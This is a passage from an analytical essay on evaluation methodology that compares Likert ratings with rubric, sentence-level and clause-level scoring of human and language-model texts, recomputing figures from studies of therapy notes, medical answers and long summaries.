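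The ceiling effect appeared only in the models' scores. Students averaged 1.4 out of 5 for register and 5.3 out of 10 for spelling, and these two criteria accounted for 45% of the 18-point gap between the groups' average totals. But they were almost useless for comparing one model with another. For spelling, the obvious cause is the threshold, because an essay with no errors and one with errors in 0.9% of its words both get 10 points.

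Creativity scores clustered at the low end. The rubric gives an essay either 10 points for creative content or 0, and the models averaged 1.4. The readers also disagreed about which essays were creative. The reliability of a single reader's score was 0.19 for creative content and 0.61 for the total. The readers' expectations about language models may explain some of the clustering. They had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each essay while scoring it.

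Plotting only the totals can hide a ceiling effect in individual criteria. The models' totals averaged between 68 and 76 and varied from essay to essay, although scores on two of the criteria that make up the total barely varied.

### Grouping texts by their human rating

Elangovan and colleagues designed a chart that compares a model judge with human annotators and also shows whether the annotators agreed with each other, which a histogram of all the ratings in a dataset doesn't show. They group the texts by median human rating. Within each group they plot every human rating next to the model judge's ratings of the same texts, and a dial above the group shows its share of the dataset. If three people each rate ten texts and seven of the texts have a median of 4, the group at 4 contains 21 human ratings, some of which may be 3s or 5s. For choices without an order, such as which of two answers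 is better, they group by the most common choice instead.

Their chart of coherence scores in SummEval showed a failing that a summary statistic had hidden. The judge, a version of Mistral Large, had a middling Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 with the human medians. It never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although nearly a quarter of the summaries had a human median of 5. It also leaned towards 3 for summaries whose human median was 2 or 4.

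Elangovan and colleagues also infer from the chart that people are more certain about extreme ratings. Only about 60% of human ratings matched the median in the groups with medians of 2, 3 and 4, compared with a larger share at 1 and 5. Part of this pattern comes from grouping by the median. With three annotators, a median of 5 requires at least two 5s, so at least two thirds of the ratings match it. A median of 3 requires only one 3, as in 1, 3 and 5. If the three annotators rated at random, 69% of ratings would match the median in the groups at 1 and 5, compared with 46% in the group at 3.

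Better evidence comes from *SHOE*, a study of image descriptions. Noack, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked five annotators to rate from 0 to 4 how similar two descriptions of an action were, such as two ways of handling a bicycle. They grouped the pairs by their most frequent rating. With this grouping, random ratings would not produce higher agreement at the ends of the scale, yet agreement was again strongest at 0 and 4. Even so, annotators can deviate from an end rating in only one direction, which makes agreement easier there.

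### Turning the chart into a number

Elangovan and colleagues summarise the chart with the *binned Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which measures how far the judge's distribution of ratings differs from the human one within each group. Suppose that three therapists and a model judge rate five notes from 1 to 5 (the ratings are invented):

| Note | Therapists | Median | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
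| B | 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4, 5, 5 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 4 |

Let H be the share of human ratings at each mark in a group, M the judge's share and Q the average of the two. The divergence for the group is

JS = ½ × sum of H × log₂(H ÷ Q) + ½ × sum of M × log₂(M ÷ Q)

where each sum covers all the marks, and a mark that nobody gave adds nothing. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no marks in common.

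The group at 4 holds notes A, B and C. Its nine human ratings are one 2, one 3, five 4s and two 5s, while the judge gave only 4s. The human sum comes to 0.17 and the judge's to 0.36, so the divergence is 0.27. The group at 5 holds notes D and E, with one 4 and five 5s from the therapists and again only 4s from the judge. Its sums are 0.53 and 0.78, and its divergence is 0.65. Weighting each group by its share of the notes gives the final figure:

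3/5 × 0.27 + 2/5 × 0.65 = 0.42

The judge matched the median exactly on notes A, B and C, but the divergence for that group is not zero because the judge's scores showed none of the variation in the therapists' scores. The measure is designed to count this difference, since Elangovan and colleagues argue that a single correct label is the wrong target when people legitimately differ.

The formula in the paper gives 0.42 for these notes, but the accompanying code gives 0.53 because it takes the square root of each group's divergence and uses natural logarithms. The paper reports 0.39 for its worked example, but its formula gives 0.25. The code also leaves out any text whose median falls between two marks, such as 3.5, which can easily happen with an even number of annotators.

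The divergence is also limited in a more basic way, because it ignores how far apart the marks are. If all the therapists gave a note 5, a judge's 4 and a judge's 1 would be scored as equally bad. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* uses the earth mover's distance to train models that predict distributions of ratings. This distance suits an ordered scale better because it accounts for how many points each rating would have to move. Neither measure can compare a 1-to-5 rating directly with a count from 0 to 23, because both require the two distributions to share the same marks.

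### How charts mislead

The number of bars is the easiest thing to get wrong. For example, notes might be split evenly among scores of 8, 9, 10 and 11 on the 23-item list. A chart with one bar for each possible total shows four bars of 25%. A chart with six bars, each covering four totals, puts all the notes in one bar, and a chart with five bars, starting at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, splits them evenly between two. The Likert ratings from the earlier example (10% 3s, 60% 4s and 30% 5s) have a tallest bar of 60%, so they look far more clustered than the rubric scores drawn as four bars of 25%, yet their range-adjusted spread is 0.15 and the rubric's is 0.05. Plotting software adds to the problem when it trims the axis to the scores that occurred, because totals between 8 and 11 then fill the whole chart.

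Charts of individual ratings and averages are not comparable either. The therapists' 15 ratings of the five invented notes have a standard deviation of 0.85, compared with 0.53 for the notes' averages and 0.49 for their medians. The most frequent individual rating is 5, but the most frequent median is 4, and none of the medians is 2, although one therapist gave note C a 2. If a researcher plots individual ratings for one scheme and averages for the other, the averaged scheme will look narrower even if the annotators behaved identically.

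Averages can also invent opinions that nobody holds. In a dataset of offensive language that *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* analyses, six people rated a joke about Donald Trump and fake news from 0 (not offensive) to 2 (offensive). Three gave it 0 and three gave it 2, so the average is 1, or "maybe", which no one chose. The paper proposes an opposition index for such cases:

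opposition = 2 × smaller of (share low, share high) × (1 − share in the middle)

The joke has an index of 1, the maximum, while six ratings of 1 would give an index of 0. The standard tests for a distribution with two peaks need many more ratings than the five or so that a text usually gets. The index works with fewer ratings, but a single careless annotator can distort it. With three annotators, one stray 0 beside two 2s gives an index of 0.67.

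Small panels can also produce peaks simply because only a few score values are possible. When there are few texts, the height of each bar is uncertain. With 50 notes, a bar at 60% has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points. If three therapists rate every note, the 150 ratings are not independent, because they still cover only 50 notes.

Longer scales make some kinds of disagreement look worse than they are. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* uses toxicity ratings on a five-point scale, with five annotators for most comments. About 85% of the comments received at least two different ratings, but some of those differences would disappear on a three-point scale. The paper also trains models to predict the variance of each text's ratings. Their average squared error is about 0.2 on two datasets with three-point scales and about 1 on the toxicity data.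 But variance grows with the square of a scale's range, so the squared error of a predicted variance grows with the fourth power. Dividing by 16 for the three-point scales and 256 for the five-point scale gives about 0.012 and 0.004, which makes the error on the toxicity data the smaller one.

A chart can mix ratings from scales of different lengths without anyone noticing. In the instructions for model judges that Elangovan and colleagues reproduce, the fluency scale runs from 1 to 3, but the experts in SummEval rated fluency from 1 to 5. If both sets of ratings were plotted together without conversion, even the judge's highest rating would look middling. The paper's detailed results are for coherence and relevance, where the scales match.

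### What to plot side by side

A fair comparison of a Likert rating and a rubric starts with the same texts and the same annotators under both schemes. Each score should run from 0 for the lowest possible value to 1 for the highest, on an axis that shows the whole range. Reading two charts of different schemes, such as the pair in the therapy-note study, is much harder without these precautions. Four plots would cover most of what a reader needs:

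- **Cumulative curves of the scores for each text.** The curve shows what share of texts scored at or below each value, so it needs no choice of bars. A vertical jump marks texts with the same score. Both curves should use averages over the same number of annotators.
- **A small histogram for each annotator under each scheme.** Noack and colleagues drew these and found that one annotator favoured 0, another favoured 4 and two stayed near the middle. A combined histogram would have blended their habits into one broad distribution.
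- **The share of texts that meet each criterion.** Bars near 0% or 100% identify criteria that add steps to the total but little or no variation. If the texts come from different sources, as in the Korean study, each source needs its own bars.
- **A scatter plot of the texts**, with the Likert average on one axis and the rubric average on the other, and thin lines showing the range of the annotators' scores in each direction.

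It is useful to print the share of tied pairs beneath the curves. Two Alexa conversations drawn at random have a 28% chance of sharing a rating, compared with 20% if ratings were spread evenly across all five points. For consistency ratings in SummEval, the chance is about two thirds. A rubric with 24 possible totals will almost always produce fewer ties, but a one-tick difference between two notes may reflect only one therapist's hesitation.

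In the scatter plot, some notes with the same Likert average may have very different rubric totals, and the lines show whether the annotators' scores for those notes overlap. If the scores don't overlap, the annotators agree on the difference recorded with the rubric; otherwise, the extra detail in the totals may be mostly noise.

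## Therapy notes scored by experts under both schemes

In the therapy-note study by Shah and colleagues, one group of experts scored the same notes under both schemes. The claim that rubric scores are broad while Likert ratings cluster comes from this study. Its published tables are detailed enough to check the claim, and the result differs for completeness, conciseness and faithfulness.

### The sessions, the notes and the list

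The sessions come from AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 transcribed motivational interviewing conversations, performed as demonstrations for training videos. According to *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), 110 show the technique used well and 23 show it used badly. AnnoMI's creators explain in *PhilHumans* (2024) that they obtained consent from the videos' owners and hired a professional transcription service. Shah and colleagues took the first 50 conversations from the good group. Their median length was 1,067 words, or about seven minutes of speech, so they are much shorter and simpler than real sessions.

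Each session has three notes. A therapist wrote one, and the language models Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large V2 each wrote one from a plain prompt. Thirteen therapists, including the five who had designed the rubric, wrote the human notes. All the notes follow the four-section SOAP format: *subjective* for what the client reports, *objective* for what the therapist observes, *assessment* for the therapist's interpretation and *plan* for the next steps.

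The rubric has six items for the subjective section, five for the objective, eight for the assessment and four for the plan. The five designers agreed perfectly about which section each item belonged in. They also rated each item's importance on five levels, from optional to mandatory, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73. A few general requirements apply to the whole note and are not among the 23 items. One mandatory requirement is that the note show that the therapist checked for dangers such as suicide. A note that omitted this check could therefore still get full marks for completeness.

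### What the evaluators did

Nine other licensed therapists evaluated the notes, and each note received two independent annotations. The rubric scores for the three qualities come from different kinds of judgement:

| Quality | What the evaluator judges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether each of the 23 items appears in its section | Share of items present |
| Conciseness | Whether each sentence serves some item in the rubric | Share of sentences that do |
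| Faithfulness | Whether the transcript supports each sentence | Share of sentences without an error |

The list is used as a set of criteria in the ordinary sense only for completeness. For conciseness, it is used to identify relevant sentences, so the name "conciseness" is slightly misleading. Mistral's notes were longer than the therapists', averaging 278 words to their 194, but scored higher for conciseness because more of their sentences matched an item on the list.

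For faithfulness, evaluators looked for a supporting passage in the transcript for each sentence and labelled the sentence as correct, misinterpreted or "out-of-nowhere". The method comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), in which annotators accept a text only if they can infer every part of it directly from the source, and reject it if even one detail is slightly altered.

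The evaluators also gave Likert ratings from 1 to 5 for the same three qualities and for how acceptable the note was overall. They seem to have rated each section separately, since in all nine combinations of quality and source, the average Likert score for whole notes equals the mean of the four section averages, apart from rounding. If they did, a note's Likert score for completeness combines eight ratings, one from each of the two evaluators for each of the four sections. That is far fewer than the 46 ticks behind its rubric score, but more than the single overall impression that "Likert rating" usually suggests.

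It is unclear whether the therapists were given definitions for the points on the Likert scale. Shah and colleagues include a codebook defining all five levels in their instructions for a model judge, but they print nothing similar for the therapists. If the therapists had only the numbers 1 to 5, the study compares a detailed rubric with an undefined scale, and some of the rubric's advantage could come from definitions that could also be added to a Likert scale.

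### The scores

The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets. Rubric scores are percentages.

| | Therapists' notes | Llama's notes | Mistral's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, rubric | 29.5 (12.4) | 39.7 (7.9) | 38.1 (7.5) |
| Completeness, Likert | 2.85 (1.09) | 3.80 (0.79) | 4.01 (0.70) |
| Conciseness, rubric | 75.6 (14.9) | 84.0 (12.1) | 91.5 (7.1) |
| Conciseness, Likert | 4.28 (0.89) | 4.83 (0.35) | 4.88 (0.35) |
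| Faithfulness, rubric | 87.0 (12.6) | 68.5 (15.1) | 71.8 (14.0) |
| Faithfulness, Likert | 4.43 (0.81) | 4.68 (0.50) | 4.90 (0.34) |
| Acceptance, Likert | 2.34 (0.75) | 3.34 (0.61) | 3.73 (0.70) |

The therapists' notes contained less than a third of the 23 items, although five of the 13 writers had helped to choose the items. Part of the reason is that a short staged conversation gives the writer nothing to record for many of them. Seven items, including homework from earlier sessions, questionnaire results and changes of medication, appeared in at most 12% of the notes from any source. Time pressure may matter too. One of the rubric's designers told Shah and colleagues that therapists do so much paperwork that they struggle to write descriptive notes.

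### Is the rubric's spread really wider?

Shah and colleagues base their claim on two charts of the evaluators' labels, which group texts by their median human rating. The published code omits texts whose median falls between two marks, which happens whenever two evaluators differ by one or three points. If the researchers used the code unchanged, the Likert chart leaves out many of the ratings on which the therapists disagreed.

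The standard deviations in the table allow a check that doesn't depend on the charts. Dividing the rubric's by 100 and the Likert scale's by 4 gives the range-adjusted spreads:

| | Therapists, rubric | Therapists, Likert | Llama, rubric | Llama, Likert | Mistral, rubric | Mistral, Likert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Conciseness | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
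| Faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The rubric has the wider spread in only three of the nine comparisons. The table gives the spread of averaged scores, whereas the charts show individual labels, so both could be right. But anyone who compares therapy notes by their scores will use the averages.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the rubric, because its standard deviations are for whole notes, and averaging over sections has made them smaller, while the Likert standard deviations were probably calculated by treating each section as a separate note. Their caption describes them as the variation over 50 notes, but that can't be right, because an average of four scores can't have a larger standard deviation than the four scores have on average. For the completeness of the therapists' notes, the four section ratings have standard deviations of 1.11, 1.06, 1.02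 and 1.03, with a mean of 1.055, yet the figure for whole notes is 1.09. Treating each section as a separate note reproduces all nine published figures to within about 0.01.

Averaging the four section ratings would leave the spread of the Likert scores unchanged if the ratings always rose and fell together, and would halve it if they were unrelated. The true spread for whole notes must lie between these limits. Anywhere in that range, the Likert scores have the wider spread for completeness with all three sources, while the rubric scores have the wider spread for the conciseness of Llama's notes and the faithfulness of both models' notes. In the other three comparisons, either scheme could have the wider spread.

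The scores for separate sections avoid the problem because both schemes then cover the same unit. The rubric has the wider spread in 22 of the 36 comparisons (four sections, three sources and three qualities). It is wider in all 12 comparisons for conciseness and nine of 12 for faithfulness, but in only one of 12 for completeness, where the difference is tiny. The claim that rubric scores have a wider spread therefore holds for conciseness and faithfulness, which evaluators scored sentence by sentence, but not for completeness, which they scored with a list of criteria.

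The Likert ratings for conciseness and faithfulness clustered near the top of the scale. Mistral averaged 4.88 for conciseness, so at least 87% of its marks were 5s. The evaluators used more of the scale for completeness.

Much of the rubric's wide spread for single sections comes from dividing by a very small number of sentences, rather than from finer judgement. In the sample note about the smoker, Llama's objective section has two sentences, so one evaluator's faithfulness score for it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If every sentence had an even chance of passing, independently of the others, scores for two-sentence sections would have a standard deviation of 35 points. The published figure for Llama's objective sections is 30 points, and the spread shrinks to 15 points when the whole note is scored.

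The seven items that hardly ever appeared explain only part of the narrow spread in rubric scores. Without them, the scale would run from 0 to 16 instead of 0 to 23, and the range-adjusted spread for the therapists' notes would rise only from 0.12 to 0.18.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

Two evaluators scored each note, so the study also shows how much of the spread in scores they agreed on. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for both schemes, along with the raw percentage agreement for the rubric and the mean squared difference between the two evaluators' scores for the Likert ratings.

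| | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, agreement | 77.6% | 85.5% | 85.9% | – |
| Rubric, alpha | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.62 | – |
| Likert, squared difference | 2.72 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 2.24 |
| Likert, alpha | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

A squared difference of 2.72 means that two therapists rating the same text for completeness were typically about 1.6 points apart. If they had picked marks from 1 to 5 at random, the squared difference would have been 4. The differences for conciseness and faithfulness are smaller mainly because most of the marks were 5s, which is why alpha is hardly better for these criteria.

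Disagreement on this scale accounts for nearly all of the wide Likert spread for completeness. When a researcher averages two marks, a quarter of their mean squared difference remains in the variance of the averages. Here that is 2.72 ÷ 4, or 0.68. The variance of the section averages, for the same section and the same source of notes, is about 0.73. So roughly nine tenths of the variation comes from the evaluators disagreeing, and very little from differences between one note and another. (The calculation assumes that the published section figures are averages of the two evaluators. If they were for single marks, disagreement as large as 2.72 would have pushed alpha below zero.)

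By the same calculation, disagreement between evaluators accounts for about 40% of the variance in the rubric's section scores for completeness. This assumes that disagreements about different items are independent. If some evaluators ticked items more generously than others, the share is higher, perhaps considerably. Even so, the rubric's completeness scores probably held more information about individual notes than the Likert ratings did, despite covering a narrower range.

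Shah and colleagues conclude that the rubric is more reliable because its alpha is 0.52 and the Likert scale's is 0.08, but the two alphas don't measure the same thing. Elangovan and colleagues list the conditions under which alpha indicates reliability, one of which is that the annotators apply the same guidelines and the same units. Each scheme may meet this condition on its own, but the two schemes have different guidelines and different units. The unit for the Likert alpha is a mark from 1 to 5. The unit for the rubric's completeness alpha must be a single tick, because the percentage of agreement and the overall frequency of ticks together give an alpha of 0.51, almost exactly the published figure.

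Evaluators can agree on many ticks without reading the note, because nearly every note contains some analysis and hardly any mentions earlier homework. Two therapists who ticked each item at random, as often as the real evaluators ticked it across the study, would agree on 69% of the ticks and reach an alpha of 0.33. If 69% is treated as the level expected by chance, the real evaluators' 77.6% agreement gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.27 instead of 0.52.

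The Likert alpha may also be too low if it was calculated with the nominal version, which treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. The ordinal version treats them as a near match. Shah and colleagues don't specify which they used. An alpha based on squared differences, calculated from the published figures for all three sources together, would be about 0.20 for completeness. The rubric's alpha would still be higher, but the comparison would be 0.27 to 0.20 rather than 0.52 to 0.08. Neither figure describes the reliability of a note's total score, which is what a clinic would use. That reliability should be higher because errors on separate items partly cancel out.

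### Telling the therapists' notes from the models'

The schemes can also be compared by how clearly each separates one source of notes from another. The gap between two average scores is easier to compare across scales when divided by the pooled standard deviation, which is the square root of the mean of the two variances. For the rubric's completeness scores, the pooled standard deviation of the therapists' and Llama's notes is √((12.4² + 7.9²) ÷ 2), or 10.4 points. The gap between their averages is 10.2 points, or 0.98 pooled standard deviations. In the table, a positive number means the model's notes scored higher than the therapists'.

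| | Llama, rubric | Llama, Likert | Mistral, rubric | Mistral, Likert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| Conciseness | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.36 | 0.89 |
| Faithfulness | −1.33 | 0.37 | −1.14 | 0.76 |

For completeness and conciseness, the Likert ratings separated Llama's notes from the therapists' at least as well as the rubric did. With 50 notes from each source, each gap has a margin of error of about ±0.4, so 0.62 and 0.81 are not reliably different. The Likert gaps are also minimums. The published standard deviations for whole notes are too large, as explained above, and the correct ones could make these gaps up to twice as big. (The rubric's first figure may be slightly high. The item-by-item results put Llama's completeness at 39.1%, not 39.7%, which would reduce the gap to 0.92.)

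The Likert ratings in this study separate the sources well despite low agreement because the averages cover 50 notes, two evaluators and four sections, and most of the disagreement cancels out over 400 marks. The ratings are therefore a serviceable guide to which source the evaluators considered more complete, though they work poorly for comparing individual notes from the same source. The comparison between sources holds only if strict and lenient evaluators scored a similar mix of sources, and Shah and colleagues don't describe how they assigned notes to the nine therapists.

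The two models ranked differently for completeness under the two schemes. Llama's notes scored 0.21 pooled standard deviations higher than Mistral's under the rubric, but 0.28 lower on the Likert scale. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and Shah and colleagues warn that the ranking of the two models might change with other data.

Where the rubric clearly did better was in locating the difference. Four items supply about three quarters of Llama's lead over the therapists in completeness:

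| Item | Section | Therapists | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Subjective | 56% | 87% | 90% |
| Observed behaviour | Objective | 53% | 96% | 98% |
| Mental status | Objective | 22% | 73% | 88% |
| Future interventions | Plan | 39% | 83% | 75% |

The therapists did better than Llama on some items, such as direct quotations (23% against 17%) and the client's stage of change (41% against 31%), which an average on a five-point scale could not have shown. The rubric includes the stage of change for approaches such as motivational interviewing, which all these sessions demonstrate, so its absence might matter more here than it counts under equal weighting.

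### Two opposite answers on faithfulness

On faithfulness the schemes contradict each other. The Likert ratings put both models above the therapists, while the sentence checks put both well below. Shah and colleagues present this as a demonstration of what the rubric adds. The results by section show where the contradiction comes from:

| Section | Therapists, rubric | Llama, rubric | Therapists, Likert | Llama, Likert |
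|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 92.0% | 95.0% | 4.64 | 4.66 |
| Objective | 85.1% | 49.0% | 4.40 | 4.75 |
| Assessment | 85.4% | 80.9% | 4.57 | 4.70 |
| Plan | 78.2% | 46.6% | 4.13 | 4.61 |

In the subjective section, Llama and the therapists were about equally faithful under both schemes. Llama's low rubric score comes almost entirely from the objective and plan sections, where evaluators found errors in about half of its sentences. Yet they rated its objective sections 4.75 out of 5 for faithfulness, Llama's highest rating for any section. Similarly, evaluators accepted 60% of the sentences in Mistral's objective sections and 44% in its plans, but rated those sections 4.94 and 4.88.

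Shah and colleagues suspect that fluent writing misled the evaluators, through the halo effect that Elangovan and colleagues warn about. If so, the evaluators missed the models' fabrications when rating whole sections and caught them when the rubric had them check each sentence. These sentence checks are close to the remedy Elangovan and colleagues propose, which is to split a text into separate facts.

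However, the two scores may also have measured different things. In the sample note, Llama's objective section describes the smoker as having "a somewhat confrontational demeanor", and its plan sets long-term goals that include improving his overall well-being. The AnnoMI transcripts contain only words, so an evaluator can't check a description of demeanour against tone of voice or facial expression. A transcript also doesn't support long-term goals that the client and therapist never discussed. Such sentences are unsupported under a strict test of attribution, but a therapist rating the section's overall faithfulness could reasonably see them as sensible inferences about an angry man who doesn't want to be there.

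The prompt encouraged sentences of this kind by instructing the models to note the client's appearance, mood, affect and speech patterns, and to set both short-term and long-term goals. The models did both whether or not the transcript provided a basis. The therapist who wrote about the same session filled the objective section mostly with feelings the client had reported. These are easy to trace to the transcript, but the section's definition explicitly excludes self-reported information. The therapist's plan was two sentences long, and Llama's was more than twice as long.

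These habits also affect completeness. Three of the four items behind Llama's lead in completeness (observed behaviour, mental status and future interventions) belong to the two sections where its faithfulness fell sharply. A statement about the client's mental status counts towards completeness whether or not the session supports it, so the same sentence can raise the completeness score and be marked as a faithfulness error. Some of the models' apparent thoroughness may therefore come from sentences that the same evaluators would reject as unsupported.

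Counting the two kinds of error separately would help decide between the explanations. The high Likert ratings would suggest carelessness or a halo effect if most of the errors were misinterpretations of what the client said, but a difference in standards would be more likely if most had no basis in the session. The evaluators recorded the kind of error, but the published tables combine the two. The models did as well as the therapists in the sections drawn from the client's own words, which favours a difference in standards. It doesn't rule out a halo effect, because those sections had few errors to overlook.

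The order of the tasks also matters, but Shah and colleagues don't report it. If an evaluator marked half the sentences in a section as errors and then rated it 4.75, they must have thought the errors unimportant. If they rated the section first, perhaps without going back to the transcript, they may not have noticed the errors.

For a clinic, the sentence checks are more useful under either explanation. Therapy notes have legal weight, and a record of something the therapist never observed is a problem even if it is plausible. But the reversal alone doesn't prove that the rubric measured faithfulness better. Proving it would take notes whose errors are already known from another source.

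### Did the evaluators know who wrote the notes?

The study contains contradictory statements about whether the experts knew the sources of the notes. Shah and colleagues describe "a blind test" in the abstract, including the version in the published proceedings. In the results, they write at one point that the sources "are revealed to the annotators" and at another that the experts rated the notes without being told. The phrase "are revealed" may be a slip for "are not revealed", which would make the statements consistent.

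Whether the evaluators knew which notes came from models matters more for the Likert ratings than for the rubric. An evaluator with strong feelings about artificial intelligence can easily move a section from a 4 to a 3, but has less freedom over whether the note mentions a follow-up appointment. If the evaluators did know, their preference for the models' notes is more striking if they were wary of such tools, as many professionals are, and means less if they were enthusiasts. Removing the names would not have completely hidden who wrote each note, because Llama's plans averaged 75 words against the therapists' 29, and the models' tendency to list short-term and long-term goals is easy to spot after a few notes.

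A smaller discrepancy is that the budget covers only 150 evaluations, while two annotations for each of 150 notes would make 300. Alpha can't be calculated from one annotation per note, so each fee presumably covered two annotations.

Shah and colleagues have promised to release the raw annotations, which would answer several of these questions. The annotations would show the spread of whole-note Likert scores, the agreement on whole-note rubric totals and the kinds of error in each section. It would still be unclear which feature of the rubric was responsible for its results, because the rubric both supplied written criteria and divided the notes into smaller units. Evaluators made 23 completeness judgements per note with the rubric and apparently four with the Likert scale, and they judged faithfulness by sentence with the rubric and by section with the Likert scale. Separating the effects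 of smaller units and written criteria would require an experiment that changed one and kept the other fixed.

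## Experiments that split one judgement into sentences, facts or errors

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes close to isolating the effect of the size of the unit being rated. Physicians rated the same answers to patients' questions both as a whole and sentence by sentence, using a five-point Likert scale each time. Both versions came with detailed definitions and examples, so neither had the advantage of clearer instructions, which the rubric may have had in the therapy-note study.

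### The same scale on a smaller unit

The experiment used 100 questions that patients had sent to K Health, an online clinic. Each question had one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1 405B. Six physicians with 3 to 15 years of experience worked in two groups of three, and each group rated the answers to half the questions. The number of batches implies that each physician rated all 150 answers assigned to their group both ways.

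The physicians rated how far they agreed that an answer was in line with current medical knowledge (correctness), addressed the question (relevance) and communicated risks. In the whole-answer version, they gave each answer one rating per quality. In the sentence version, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences, each highlighted in turn within the full answer.

Bologna and colleagues reduced the five-point scale to three categories (agree, neutral and disagree) before measuring agreement. They compared the sentence ratings directly, and also combined each physician's sentence ratings into yes-or-no verdicts on the whole answer. An answer counted as incorrect if at least one sentence was incorrect, as relevant if at least one was relevant, and as communicating risks if at least one did so. The table reports agreement as Randolph's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the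 agreement expected if raters picked categories at random with equal probability.

| | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Rating individual sentences raised agreement on correctness but cut agreement on relevance by more than half. Agreement on risks also rose, but the size of the gain depends on how the sentence ratings are combined, and Bologna and colleagues draw no conclusion from it.

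The drop for relevance probably occurs because the question doesn't suit single sentences. The study defines a relevant answer as one that addresses all the concerns in the patient's question, which a single sentence can rarely do. The combined verdicts had a kappa of 0.29, which for a yes-or-no verdict means that two physicians agreed 64% of the time. In more than a third of cases, then, they disagreed about whether an answer contained even one relevant sentence. Some physicians were probably reluctant to call any sentence relevant by itself, since it is hard to believe that so many answers came close to missing the question entirely. One physician described the highlighted sentences as "kind of tricky" because they had to be read in context.

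### Agreement when almost everything is correct

The gain for correctness is less impressive than it looks, because Randolph's kappa takes no account of how often people use each category:

kappa = (observed agreement − 1/c) ÷ (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of categories. With two categories, a kappa of 0.88 means that physicians agreed on 94% of the combined verdicts. But they hardly ever found an error. The average correctness scores from the sentence ratings were 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians who wrote answers. If these are the shares of answers with no incorrect sentence, raters who objected equally rarely but at random would also agree on about 94% of the verdicts. A kappa of 0.88 therefore doesn't show that the physician raters agreed on which answers were wrong.

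The same calculation is rougher for whole answers because some ratings were neutral. Physicians agreed about 83% of the time, compared with at most 78% if their objections had been random. Bologna and colleagues chose Randolph's kappa because they consider it better suited to experts than Krippendorff's alpha, which would have corrected for the lopsided ratings. The answers contained so few errors that the experiment could hardly show whether checking sentences helps physicians agree about errors.

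The physicians also re-rated six answers at the end of the study. On correctness, they matched their own earlier ratings 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% for sentences. On relevance the figures were 86% and 64%, and on risks 47% and 67%. Six answers are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign here that rating smaller units makes a physician more consistent about correctness.

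### Clauses in long summaries

Bologna and colleagues wanted to know whether an earlier finding about summaries would extend to medical answers and to other qualities. That finding came from *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), which examined faithfulness in 120 summaries, each about 200 words or longer, of science-fiction stories or biomedical articles. To get smaller units, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, and three annotators marked each clause as faithful or not. A summary's score was the share of faithful clauses.

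The table shows how much the three annotators' scores for the same summary differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The largest improvement comes from the least controlled comparison. For the stories, Krishna and colleagues reused whole-summary ratings from an earlier project, in which other people had scored the summaries from 1 to 100. For the biomedical articles, they collected new whole-summary ratings on a five-point scale. In both cases, the clause version replaced degrees of faithfulness with a yes or no, so the scale changed along with the unit.

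Averaging also makes scores more alike, even if annotators agree no more often than chance. A summary of 227 words has roughly 23 clauses. If each annotator had an 80% chance of approving each clause, their totals would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, close to the published figures for clauses. Similar totals therefore don't show that the annotators objected to the same clauses.

Other results suggest that the clause judgements contained real information. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses by changing names or adding negations, then mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators classified 93% of the clauses correctly, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.71. Correlations between the human scores and automatic metrics also varied less with the choice of annotators when the scores came from clauses. On the biomedical summaries, the resulting margin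 of uncertainty was 0.15 wide on average, compared with 0.35 for whole-summary ratings. Random clause marks would not have produced such stable correlations.

At least for these few systems, both methods produced the same ranking, but the clause scores made it more certain.

### Rating only half the sentences

Rating an answer in smaller units takes longer. The physicians spent an average of 239 seconds rating a whole answer and 460 seconds rating its sentences. They found the sentence version harder and were no more confident in their ratings, although in a closing survey they reported less frustration with it.

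Bologna and colleagues propose rating three sentences per answer instead of six, which they expect to cost about as much as rating the whole answer. Scores based on three sentences had a rank correlation above 0.8 with scores based on all six. However, the three sentences are among the six, so the two scores would be correlated even if the ratings of different sentences in an answer were unrelated. In that case, the Pearson correlation would be √(3/6), or 0.71.

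The time saving is also an estimate. It assumes that rating half the sentences takes half the time, but a physician has to read the question and the full answer either way. In a timing test by Krishna and colleagues, annotators took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary, but 41 seconds per clause overall, because they had to become familiar with the source first. Those sources were thousands of words long, so the effect should be much smaller for a short medical answer.

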